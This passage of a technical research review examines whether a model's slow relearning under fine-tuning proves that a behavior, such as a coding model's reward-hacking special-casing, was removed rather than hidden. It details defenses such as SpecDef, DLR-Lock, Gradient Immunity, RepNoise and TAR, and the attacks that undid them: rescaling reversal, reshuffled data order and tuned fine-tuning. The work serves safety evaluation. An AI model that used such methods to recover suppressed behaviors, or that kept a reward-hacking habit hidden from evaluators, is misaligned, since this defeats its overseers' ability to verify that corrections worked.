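The condition number, $\mathrm{cond}$, is 1 for the original model and 10,000 for the released one. If the step size suits the sharpest direction, each step removes only a fraction $1/\mathrm{cond}$ of the error in the flattest direction, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number.

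The developer could also have written $b$ as $100c$. The curvature of $c$ would be 10,000, and the condition number would again be 10,000. With a step size of 0.0001, training would learn $b$ in one step but $a$ slowly. With a step size of 1, the error in $b$ would grow to 9,999 after one step and keep growing. Sharp curvature can therefore make training unstable, but with a small enough step size, it slows only the learning that depends on flatter directions.

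Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tested a larger version of the example. They multiplied one matrix by 100 and divided another by 100, then trained both so that their product would match a target. The rescaling leaves the product unchanged, but they prove that the condition number grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the factor. Plain gradient descent was stable only at the smallest of three step sizes, and its loss stayed orders of magnitude above what it reached without the rescaling. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight using recent gradients, converged at all three step sizes, but more slowly than without the rescaling. The apparent size of the obstacle therefore depends on the optimizer. Sakamoto and colleagues add that an attacker can detect such a rescaling from the sizes of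 the weights and reverse it with negligible effort.

### Sharper curvature in a language model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply the same idea to language models with up to 20 billion parameters. They want to protect models whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. They define a class of changes, called spectral reparameterizations, that turn a model $f_\theta$ into a model $f_{\theta'}$ and meet two conditions:

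$$\sigma_1(H_{\theta'}) \ge c \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(f_{\theta'}, f_\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ measures the sharpest curvature. The first condition requires this curvature to be at least $c$, which the developer can set as high as they like. The second requires the function to stay the same up to a small error $\varepsilon$.

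The method, SpecDef, works on individual weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts a layer that divides by $\alpha$ in the same directions. Together, the two layers compute the same function as the original matrix. This is the $b = 100c$ version of the example, applied to a matrix.

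A theorem connects the stretching to the curvature. If some block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$, in which $B$ is one of the weight matrices, then

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge q\,\sigma_1(B)$$

The number $q$ depends on how strongly $A$ and $C$ stretch their inputs and on how well the directions of the three matrices line up. As long as $q$ is not zero, raising $\sigma_1(B)$ forces the sharpest curvature to rise too.

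To get from curvature to speed, Rosati and colleagues use classical results about gradient descent. For a smooth convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\delta$ of the minimum after

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\delta}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the start, $\theta_*$ is the solution and $L$ here stands for a bound on the curvature. Sharper curvature raises this number. But the number says how many steps are enough in the worst case, so raising it does not prove that any particular run will be slow. In the experiments, small values of $\alpha$ sometimes made fine-tuning faster. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method only for large values, where an ordinary learning rate makes training diverge and a safe one is too small to have any effect.

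One of their experiments comes close to demonstrating obstruction directly. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after an unlearning method called ELM had made it forget hazardous biology. It answered 20% of the test questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, but fine-tuning brought it above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on which of five learning rates they used. They then applied SpecDef to five of its layers with $\alpha = 10{,}000$. At all five learning rates, fine-tuning now ruined the model's general ability to predict text within about ten steps, and its score on the biology questions stayed at or below 20%. SpecDef by itself changed scores on five benchmarks by at most one point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

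The two versions compute almost the same function, and the second contains whatever knowledge the first did. Someone who judged them by their resistance to fine-tuning would conclude that the knowledge was hidden in the first and removed from the second.

Switching to optimizers that take curvature into account did not help much. Of the three that Rosati and colleagues tried, Muon was the most effective, but it could train the model only when $\alpha$ was 1,000 and diverged at 100,000. A tester who tried several learning rates and optimizers might therefore still miss the knowledge. However, SpecDef blocks training on all data, so the tester could notice the problem by trying and failing to teach the model something harmless. Rosati and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest that later versions could restrict training only on particular kinds of data.

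### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their approach cannot stop an attacker who understands it. Their first result is that if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components do not amplify signals much, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They also considered making the gradients very noisy, but rejected this because Athalye and colleagues had shown that attackers can easily get around noisy gradients.

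The second result gives the cost of undoing the change. If the largest singular value in the model is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by spreading the stretching over more layers, which makes the model about $k$ times larger. The root makes this cheap. A factor of one billion falls to 1,000 for $k = 3$ and to 178 for $k = 4$, so the attacker's cost grows only with the logarithm of $\alpha$.

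They tested this on the same unlearned Llama model, with SpecDef applied to a single layer and $\alpha$ at one billion. Training still diverged when the attacker had reduced the factor to 1,000. With the factor at 178, the model passed 60% on the biology questions after 30 steps, compared with 80 steps for the version without SpecDef. In the same study, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data needed about 126 steps at this learning rate. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the knowledge had been in the Llama model's weights throughout.

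The attack takes more resources when SpecDef has changed every layer. For a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the protected model about 4 times larger when $\alpha$ was 100,000 and about 10 times larger when it was 10 million. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can deter attackers with little skill or computing power but offer no security against determined ones. They still see a use for these methods when there is no attacker, for example to keep a model from learning reward hacking during later training. If the developer of the coding model adopted SpecDef for this reason, the 2,000 steps would no longer be evidence of removal, even though the developer did not intend to deceive anyone.

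### A network that is expensive to train

Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that any simple change of coordinates can withstand an informed attacker, so they changed the network's structure instead. A model that is only answering a question can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. Training has to store or recompute them because the backward pass needs them. Their method, DLR-Lock, makes this difference as large as possible. It replaces each feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a transformer layer, with a chain of 140 to 150 very thin layers that together have about as many weights as the block. The developer first trains each chain to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's next-word probabilities.

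To measure the protection, they define a locking factor $\kappa$. Let $C(f \to p)$ be the lowest cost, in hours of GPU time, at which an attacker can bring a model $f$ to performance $p$ on some task. A locked model $g$ has a locking factor of $\kappa$ if

$$C(g \to p) \ge \kappa\, C(f \to p)$$

for every task and every level of performance, and if its loss on every task is less than a small tolerance above that of $f$. The lowest cost here runs over all strategies that the attacker can afford, so it is a version of $C^*$ measured in computing time.

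The measured slowdown depends heavily on what one counts. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on Wikipedia text, with and without the lock. The table shows how much more the locked model needed to reach its own best loss. It never reached the unlocked model's best loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Arithmetic operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.8 times | 6.4 times | 109 times |
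| 1.7 billion | 10.0 times | 13.3 times | 189 times |

The GPU times come from unoptimized software, so they overstate how much time a skilled attacker would need. A tester who counted only steps or tokens would miss most of the additional GPU time. None of these figures is a proven locking factor, because an untried strategy might need less compute.

DLR-Lock preserves the original function less exactly than SpecDef does. The smallest model predicted ordinary web text as well as before, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to using no more training data to copy the large model than to copy the small one.

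They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works but cannot afford to train a comparable model or distill one from the locked model's outputs, since no lock could stop an attacker who can do either. They also concede that an attacker can turn the chains back into ordinary blocks. This costs about as much as locking the model did, but one attacker could do it once and share the unlocked model.

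These experiments show that a usable model can be hard to train, but they measure how a model learns new text, not how a suppressed behavior returns. It is less clear with DLR-Lock than with SpecDef that such a behavior would survive, because DLR-Lock discards the old blocks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a fresh network that imitated an unlearned model's outputs relearned much more slowly than that model did. But DLR-Lock keeps the old attention weights and copies what each block does to the model's internal states, so it would probably carry over more of a hidden behavior than imitating outputs alone.

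### A layer that blocks chosen gradients

SpecDef and DLR-Lock both slow down harmless fine-tuning as well. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to block only training on harmful examples. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last transformer layer, followed by an adapter that reverses its effect. Let the row vector $h$ be the model's internal state at one token. The inserted layer computes

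$$y = s\,h, \qquad s = h W h^{\mathsf T}$$

so it changes the length of $h$ but keeps its direction. The developer collects the internal states for a set of harmful examples and chooses a symmetric matrix $W$ such that $hW = 0$ for all of them. Every term in the layer's gradient contains the factor $hW$, so the gradient is zero for these examples and the earlier layers learn nothing from them.

The adapter recovers $h$ from $y$. Since $yWy^{\mathsf T} = s^2 \cdot s = s^3$, the cube root gives the factor to divide by:

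$$h = y\,\big(yWy^{\mathsf T}\big)^{-1/3}$$

But these two parts conflict. If $hW$ is exactly zero, then $s$ is zero and the layer outputs zero whatever $h$ was, so the adapter can't recover $h$. For example, suppose $h$ has two entries and $W$ keeps only the second. The state $(3, 0)$ gives $s = 0$ and is lost. The state $(3, 0.01)$ gives $s = 0.0001$, and the layer shrinks it to $(0.0003, 0.000001)$, from which the adapter can restore it.

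Huang and colleagues resolve the conflict by giving up exact zeros. They build $W$ from directions in which the harmful states are very small but usually not zero, so the adapter works on practically every input. They had another reason to do so, because an exact solution existed only for sets of up to 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. They then add an explicit rule to the backward pass. It sets the gradient to zero whenever

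$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} \le \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ that the developer fixes before release. In the example, $(3, 0.01)$ has a ratio of about 0.0033, so a threshold of 0.0036, which they used in one setting, would block it.

In this version, only the rule blocks the gradient. Whenever $s$ is positive, the layer and the adapter together return $h$ unchanged. By the chain rule, they also leave the gradient unchanged, because the layer shrinks it and the adapter enlarges it by the same factor. The resulting model computes the same outputs as before, but its backward pass returns a gradient of zero for selected examples. Of the three constructions, this is the closest to gradient masking in image classifiers. It is also the reverse of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, in which the attacker keeps the forward pass and substitutes a more useful gradient.

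Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmful examples from three datasets. Without protection, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1–7% to 21.5–78%. With protection, it did not change in any of the six cases. On two of the datasets, however, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the inserted layer, with the threshold set to block all of them. Only the layers before the inserted one could be trained, so they received no gradient from these examples and could barely change.

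The rule spared all of the harmless examples on those two datasets, and 79% and 69% of them on the third. Training on harmless data would therefore be mostly normal, and the check that reveals SpecDef would detect little wrong here.

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot delete, bypass, replace or retrain the inserted component, for example because the developer has merged it with neighboring layers, though they have only a preliminary version of such a merger. Without this protection, the most obvious attack, removing the layer and its adapter, would restore the original model, so the 0% increase is not evidence of what the weights contain. They also concede that the rule may not block harmful examples unlike those the developer collected, and that training on such examples gradually destroys the blocking. In one test, continued training at a high learning rate on data unlike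 the developer's examples reduced the share of harmful examples that the rule blocked from 100% to zero.

### Could ordinary training create an obstruction?

The developers in all three cases built the obstacle on purpose, whereas the developer of the coding model only gave it corrective training. An experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues suggests that gradient descent does not easily find such obstacles. They trained a small network for handwritten digits to keep its function while either moving its weights far away or sharpening its curvature, and tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run came close to what simple rescaling achieves on either goal without changing the function. They consider training for such obstacles self-defeating, because the developer has to use optimization to find weights that resist optimization.

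This is a good reason not to assume obstruction whenever a model relearns slowly. But the network had only two layers, and neither distance nor curvature directly measures how hard a model is to fine-tune. The experiment also required the network to keep its whole function, while corrective training is meant to change part of it. One-step adversarial training did produce misleading gradients in image classifiers without anyone designing them.

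There is also some evidence that the way a developer trains a model can make it harder to fine-tune. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch while updating only a secret 70% of the weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, one of these models scored 63.8% on a question-answer matching task, compared with 79.4% for a model trained normally. However, as Sakamoto and colleagues point out, both kinds of model scored near chance on two-choice tasks like this one before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether they started out equally capable.

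The risk is greater with defenses that train a model against simulated fine-tuning, because they reward slow relearning directly.

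## Fine-tuning defenses under longer and more varied attacks

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a developer who releases them can't count on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have proposed many defenses to make such fine-tuning fail. Like the developer of the coding model, their designers cite as evidence that the unwanted behavior returned slowly, or not at all, under the fine-tuning they tried. Other researchers have since attacked several of these defenses for longer or in other ways.

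### RepNoise

Domenic Rosati, who later led the work on SpecDef, proposed RepNoise (short for representation noising) with colleagues in 2024. It trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. The idea is that fine-tuning then has little to build on. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the loss for this kind of defense as

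$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,L_h(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

The first term keeps the model useful and makes it refuse harmful requests. $L_h$ is the model's loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes those answers less likely. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations on a set of harmful examples $\mathcal{D}_h$. In RepNoise, this term measures how far those activations are from noise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

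The defense's designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defense. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the goal was to remove harmful information from the model.

A low value of $R_{\text{purge}}$ does not prove that this has happened. The penalty compares the overall distribution of the activations with that of noise. The activations could resemble noise overall and still differ from one harmful question to the next in a way that later layers could learn to use, just as a well-encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key. The penalty also applies only to the activations that the released weights produce, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

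### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model directly against fine-tuning. They mainly used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to restrict an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

TAR has two phases. The first, Random Mapping, pushes the model's internal state at each token of hazardous text toward a random vector that is fixed for that token. In the second phase, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have worked less well. The objective is

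$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The second part preserves the model's behavior on harmless text, and the two constants $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

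Adversarial training for image classifiers has a similar form, but it tries to minimize the loss on the worst permitted image. TAR minimizes an average over attacks from a chosen set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. For biology, this set held six 64-step attacks that differed in data and learning rate. The objective does not include attacks outside the set.

Computing the exact gradient would mean differentiating through every step of the simulated attack. TAR runs the attack in full, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original ones:

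$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \;\approx\; \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')\big|_{\theta'=\text{attack}(\theta)}$$

This treats the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation relies on the same shortcut.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. An earlier method had rewarded a high prediction loss on the hazardous text after the simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss exploded during the first few steps of the attack but remained low at later ones, so the defense disrupted the start of the attack without stopping it. They switched to rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

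### How well TAR did in its designers' tests

The published conference version, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025), reports up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The table shows each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. Entries labeled as averages are averaged over the attacks. RMU is the unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random direction.

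| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR did much better than RMU, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the domain.

An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, since an attacker can use whichever attack works best. For example, the 35.2% average accuracy in biosecurity could come from 24 attacks that leave accuracy at about 32% and two that restore it to 70%. Some attacks did succeed. According to the 2024 version, TAR was not robust to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common method that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

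One ablation shows how much TAR depended on its choice of simulated attacks. An attack that trained on both harmless and hazardous text had broken earlier versions. Without a similar attack in the simulated set, biosecurity accuracy after attacks of this type was 58.7%. Adding one reduced this to 29.7% and lowered the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch known weaknesses. But the result also suggests that other attacks missing from the set would be more effective than those in it.

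Another ablation, in which Tamirisa and colleagues left out Random Mapping, is more relevant to the question of removal. This model answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack. After the attacks it averaged 35.5%, almost the same as the full version's 35.2%. Fine-tuning, mostly on biology text, had made it worse at biology questions. Before the attacks, the model still had some of the knowledge, since anyone could get it by asking. But it resisted fine-tuning about as well as the full version did, so a developer who judged removal by that resistance could not have told the two models apart.

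The loss during the attacks supports the same conclusion. In a 1,000-step attack using biology text, it never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.1%. For roughly the first 200 steps, the model's predictions stayed close to a uniform distribution over tokens. As with Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed medical models, ignorance of the subject alone would not have this effect. Something in the TAR model kept the loss high despite the training, so $o$ was large, whatever the value of $s$.

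Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks between 8 and 64 steps. Longer simulated attacks produced a higher and longer plateau in the loss. They present this as a benefit, because a developer can increase resistance by using more computation. But because how long the resistance lasts depends on a setting of the defense, it is an unreliable guide to how much knowledge is left.

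Two checks for an obstacle to training give mixed results. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and its accuracy on hazardous questions by only 2 points, so training on harmless data works, unlike with SpecDef. However, where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was also low. The attack had damaged the model instead of teaching it biology. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker needs a working model, but a failed attack that ruins the model gives little evidence about what was in the weights before.

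### From 5,000 steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps. The conference version claims only "hundreds of steps", and its attacks ran for 500.

In a later appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues report two faults. First, the data meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a significant amount of hazardous text. This left a weakness that attackers could exploit through the model's input, and it disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data and retrained the model.

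The second fault concerned the order of the training examples. The software had ignored the random seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues set and used a default one, so the test attacks presented the examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The loss stayed on its plateau for 500 steps every time, but then the runs diverged from one another. TAR had therefore been unintentionally stronger against the orders it was trained on than against others. The image classifiers that learned to resist one particular attack had a similar weakness, but in TAR's case just reshuffling the data was enough to expose it.

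The corrected result is still better than the results of the older methods in the comparison. For example, a model treated with LLMU, one of the older methods, returned to an ordinary loss on biology text in under 20 steps.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues had discovered the problem with the order of the examples. They tested the RepNoise and TAR models that the designers had released, mostly using attacks within the range the designers said the models could withstand.

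The re-evaluation of RepNoise used the original model, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. It differed only in shuffling the fine-tuning examples, which the original evaluation had not done, and in running each attack five times with different random seeds. The scores in the RepNoise paper fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as a fine-tuned Llama 2 model without the defense.

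Running an attack once can easily hide this. If an attack breaks a defense with probability $p$ each time, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, a designer who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of seeing the defense hold, but an attacker who repeats the same attack five times has a 67% chance of breaking it. The developer of the coding model has the same problem if the 2,000 steps come from a single run.

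For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the designers' own attacks, again with five seeds each, and found that changing the seed could make this defense fail too. They then made small changes to the tests of both defenses, varying the implementation of the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the fine-tuning data, and the prompt format in the final test. Each kind of change could make a defense look much weaker, and some results contradicted the original claims.

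None of these attacks required the analysis that goes into an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues mostly repeated ordinary fine-tuning with different incidental choices, so a determined attacker could probably do more than their results show.

They still see some value in such defenses, since even a breakable one may make an attack harder. They recommend that designers state precisely which attacks a defense should withstand, and cite a rating for burglar-resistant safes which certifies that an expert with common tools will need more than 15 minutes to break in. A comparable claim for a model would be "Withstands 500 steps of these 26 attacks." This would be useful to know, but it would not imply that the behavior had been removed.

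### Tuning the attack to each model

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turned this sort of re-testing into a standard benchmark, *TAMPERBENCH*. They evaluated 21 models against nine attacks. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and others on harmless data, which can also weaken refusals. One altered the model's internal states without changing its weights. They ran an automated search over 40 settings for each pair of model and attack.

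They score harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a measure of how useful a model's answer is to someone who makes a harmful request. An attack that also wrecks the model's abilities shouldn't count in full, so they accept only settings that lower accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. If $S$ is the harmfulness after an attack $a$ with settings $c$, $U$ is the accuracy afterward and $U_0$ the accuracy before, the worst case is

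$$S_{\max} = \max_{a,\,c}\,\{\,S(a,c) : U(a,c) \ge 0.9\,U_0\,\}$$

This was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 with defenses, including TAR, for which Hossain and colleagues used weights released by the designers. They conclude that current defenses of this type largely fail once someone tunes the attack.

The benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Tamirisa and colleagues never claimed that TAR helped much with that. In their own tests, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning a model with TAR and 72.5% after fine-tuning one with ordinary refusal training. The result from *TAMPERBENCH* is therefore weak evidence about TAR's main use, restricting knowledge. Across the field, designers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the best defenses withstand only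 several hundred when other people test them, according to a review by Stephen Casper and others that Hossain and colleagues cite.

### Four ways to anticipate an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that different defenses fail in similar ways because of how designers build them. They sorted the training losses of fifteen defenses into four templates. Each template adds to or changes the ordinary loss $L_{\text{align}}$ to represent a future attack.

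| Template | Change to the loss | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$ | Behavior under changes $\delta$ within a limited set $\Delta$ | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | $-\beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$ | Activations at the released weights | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | $\lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the model after a simulated attack | Behavior along a short attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
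| Coupling | $L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h,\mathcal{D}_c)$ | A link between harmful training and damage to other abilities | SEAM, SDD |

In the last row, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of harmless examples. Coupling defenses allow harmful fine-tuning but are designed to make it ruin the model. For example, SDD trains a model to answer harmful questions with fluent text about something else, so that undoing this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions. CTRAP has the same aim but uses a simulated attack. Most of the other defenses are meant to stop the model from learning the harmful behavior at all.

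Booster comes closest to gradient masking. It simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. If $g = \nabla L_h(\theta)$ is the harmful gradient and the step has length $\alpha$, then for a short step

$$L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx \alpha\,\lVert g\rVert$$

The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the gradient, and training can lower the penalty by making the gradient small at the released weights. Defensive distillation was also meant to protect a classifier by making its gradients smaller.

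A small gradient in one place may not slow an attacker for long. Suppose the harmful loss depends on one weight and has a slope of 0.01 until the weight has moved by 0.1, and a slope of 1 after that. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight by 0.001 per step and takes 100 steps to cross the nearly flat part, and the next step is a hundred times longer. A tester who stops after 64 steps sees almost no progress and might conclude that the behavior can't return. The plateau would delay Adam much less, because Adam enlarges its steps when recent gradients have been small. Zloczower and colleagues regard such a plateau as one possible mechanism and do not claim that every defense has one.

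Their general argument does not depend on it. In all four templates, the designer chooses a region, a set of activations, an attack length or a link before releasing the model, and nothing maintains it afterward. An attacker who keeps training will eventually leave the conditions the defense covers. Designers can extend those conditions, but they have to stop at some point, and the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released model. This makes continued resistance doubtful but does not rule it out, since a defense might work far beyond the conditions it was trained for. TAR did so to some extent, since its simulated attacks were 64 steps long and its plateau lasted 500 steps.

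### Three epochs of the same attack

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defenses to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model and the undefended originals on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, which gives 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, as Hossain and colleagues did, and general ability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

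In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. After three epochs on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so having a defense made almost no difference, whichever one it was.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes increases as small as 0.022, so the results are less uniform than the count suggests. These selected runs, all at the highest learning rate, show the range.

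| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | not stated | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | not stated | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely in its run, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while general ability dropped to about the level of guessing, so the resulting model would be of little use to an attacker.

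VAA on Zephyr is the exception to the general pattern, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA gives more weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning, and it perturbs the model's parameters during training. It is unclear why this worked on Zephyr and not on the other models. The defended Zephyr also started with much less general ability than the undefended one (0.425 against 0.664), so it may be harmless partly because it is less capable.

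Longer training, the focus of the paper's title and main argument, may not be what defeated most of these defenses. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. If a defense had been delaying the attack, harmfulness should have risen later. For many of the pairs tested, the defense seems to have offered little protection against this attack from the start, and a shorter test would have shown that too. The measurements can't establish the minimum amount of training needed, because the early ones were taken while the learning rate was still rising.

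Another limit is that Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single seed. This matters given what Qi and colleagues found, although a different seed would hardly reverse an average rise of 0.372. They also used only one dataset and one training objective. They had to adapt one defense from unlearning biology to refusing harmful requests, so its failure may not reflect how the original would perform. They chose the settings for four defenses partly by using the same 600 questions they later used to measure general ability. Finally, they did not test RepNoise or any other defense that tries to remove harmful information, even though the designers of these defenses come closest to claiming removal.

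### Whether the behavior came back or the model learned it again

The re-tests refute the claim that these defenses are durable, at least for the models and attacks involved. One successful attack is enough to refute such a claim, as it was with image classifiers. An adversarial example also proves that the classifier makes an error, because the attack leaves the classifier unchanged. But fine-tuning changes the model, so when a defended model gives harmful answers after 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples, it may have kept the behavior all along or learned it from those examples.

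On Llama 3.1, defended and undefended models ended up equally harmful, which shows that the defenses no longer had any effect. But this doesn't show whether the defenses had removed the behavior, because training could then have taught it to both models until they reached the same level. To distinguish these cases, a tester would need to run the same attack on a model that had never been trained on the behavior, and none of these studies includes that comparison. For refusals, it is hard even to define such a model, since one with no safety training might comply with harmful requests without having learned to do so from any particular data.

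Recovery without training is better evidence that knowledge remained in the model. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a different prompt brings out hazardous knowledge that it doesn't supply, the knowledge was already in the model. The first release of TAR, for example, was vulnerable to changed inputs. Tamirisa and colleagues no longer saw this vulnerability after cleaning their data, so it is evidence about the first release only.

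Suppose someone finds a procedure that restores special-casing in the coding model after 1,500 steps. The developer can no longer say that the model withstands 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. But a model never trained to special-case would learn to do so in 400 steps, so 1,500 steps would be more than enough to teach the behavior from scratch. If the procedure needed only 100 steps, and no procedure could teach the never-trained model that quickly, some part of the behavior must have survived the correction.

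## How far the comparison with adversarial examples holds

The history of image defenses suggests an argument against treating slow relearning as proof of removal:

1. Image defenses often resisted gradient attacks because they masked gradients, while the errors remained.
2. A relearning test has the same form as a gradient attack on a classifier, since both are searches that can fail even when their target exists.
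3. Training can become harder while the behavior stays in the weights.
4. So resistance to relearning is, on its own, weak evidence that a behavior is gone.

The shared form is easy to see in how Deeb and Roger write the aim of unlearning. The developer chooses a method $U$ that minimizes what the best attack can recover:

$$\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)\big]$$

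Here $T$ is the set of facts that the attacker may train on, and $V$ is the set of facts in the test. As in adversarial training, the inner maximum covers everything the attacker might do, so running one attack gives only a lower bound on it.

The conclusion does not depend on evidence from image classifiers, because SpecDef alone shows that a language model can resist fine-tuning without having lost anything. The image defenses add evidence about how easily this happens and how long capable researchers can overlook it. But several differences between classifiers and language models affect how much of this evidence carries over.

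### What a slow return rules out

Call a return slow if it takes at least about as long as teaching the behavior to a never-trained reference. Suppose, for illustration, that a slow return has a probability of 0.9 if the behavior was removed, 0.9 if it was obstructed and 0.1 if it was only suppressed. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{slow}) \propto P(\text{slow}\mid\text{state})\,P(\text{state})$$

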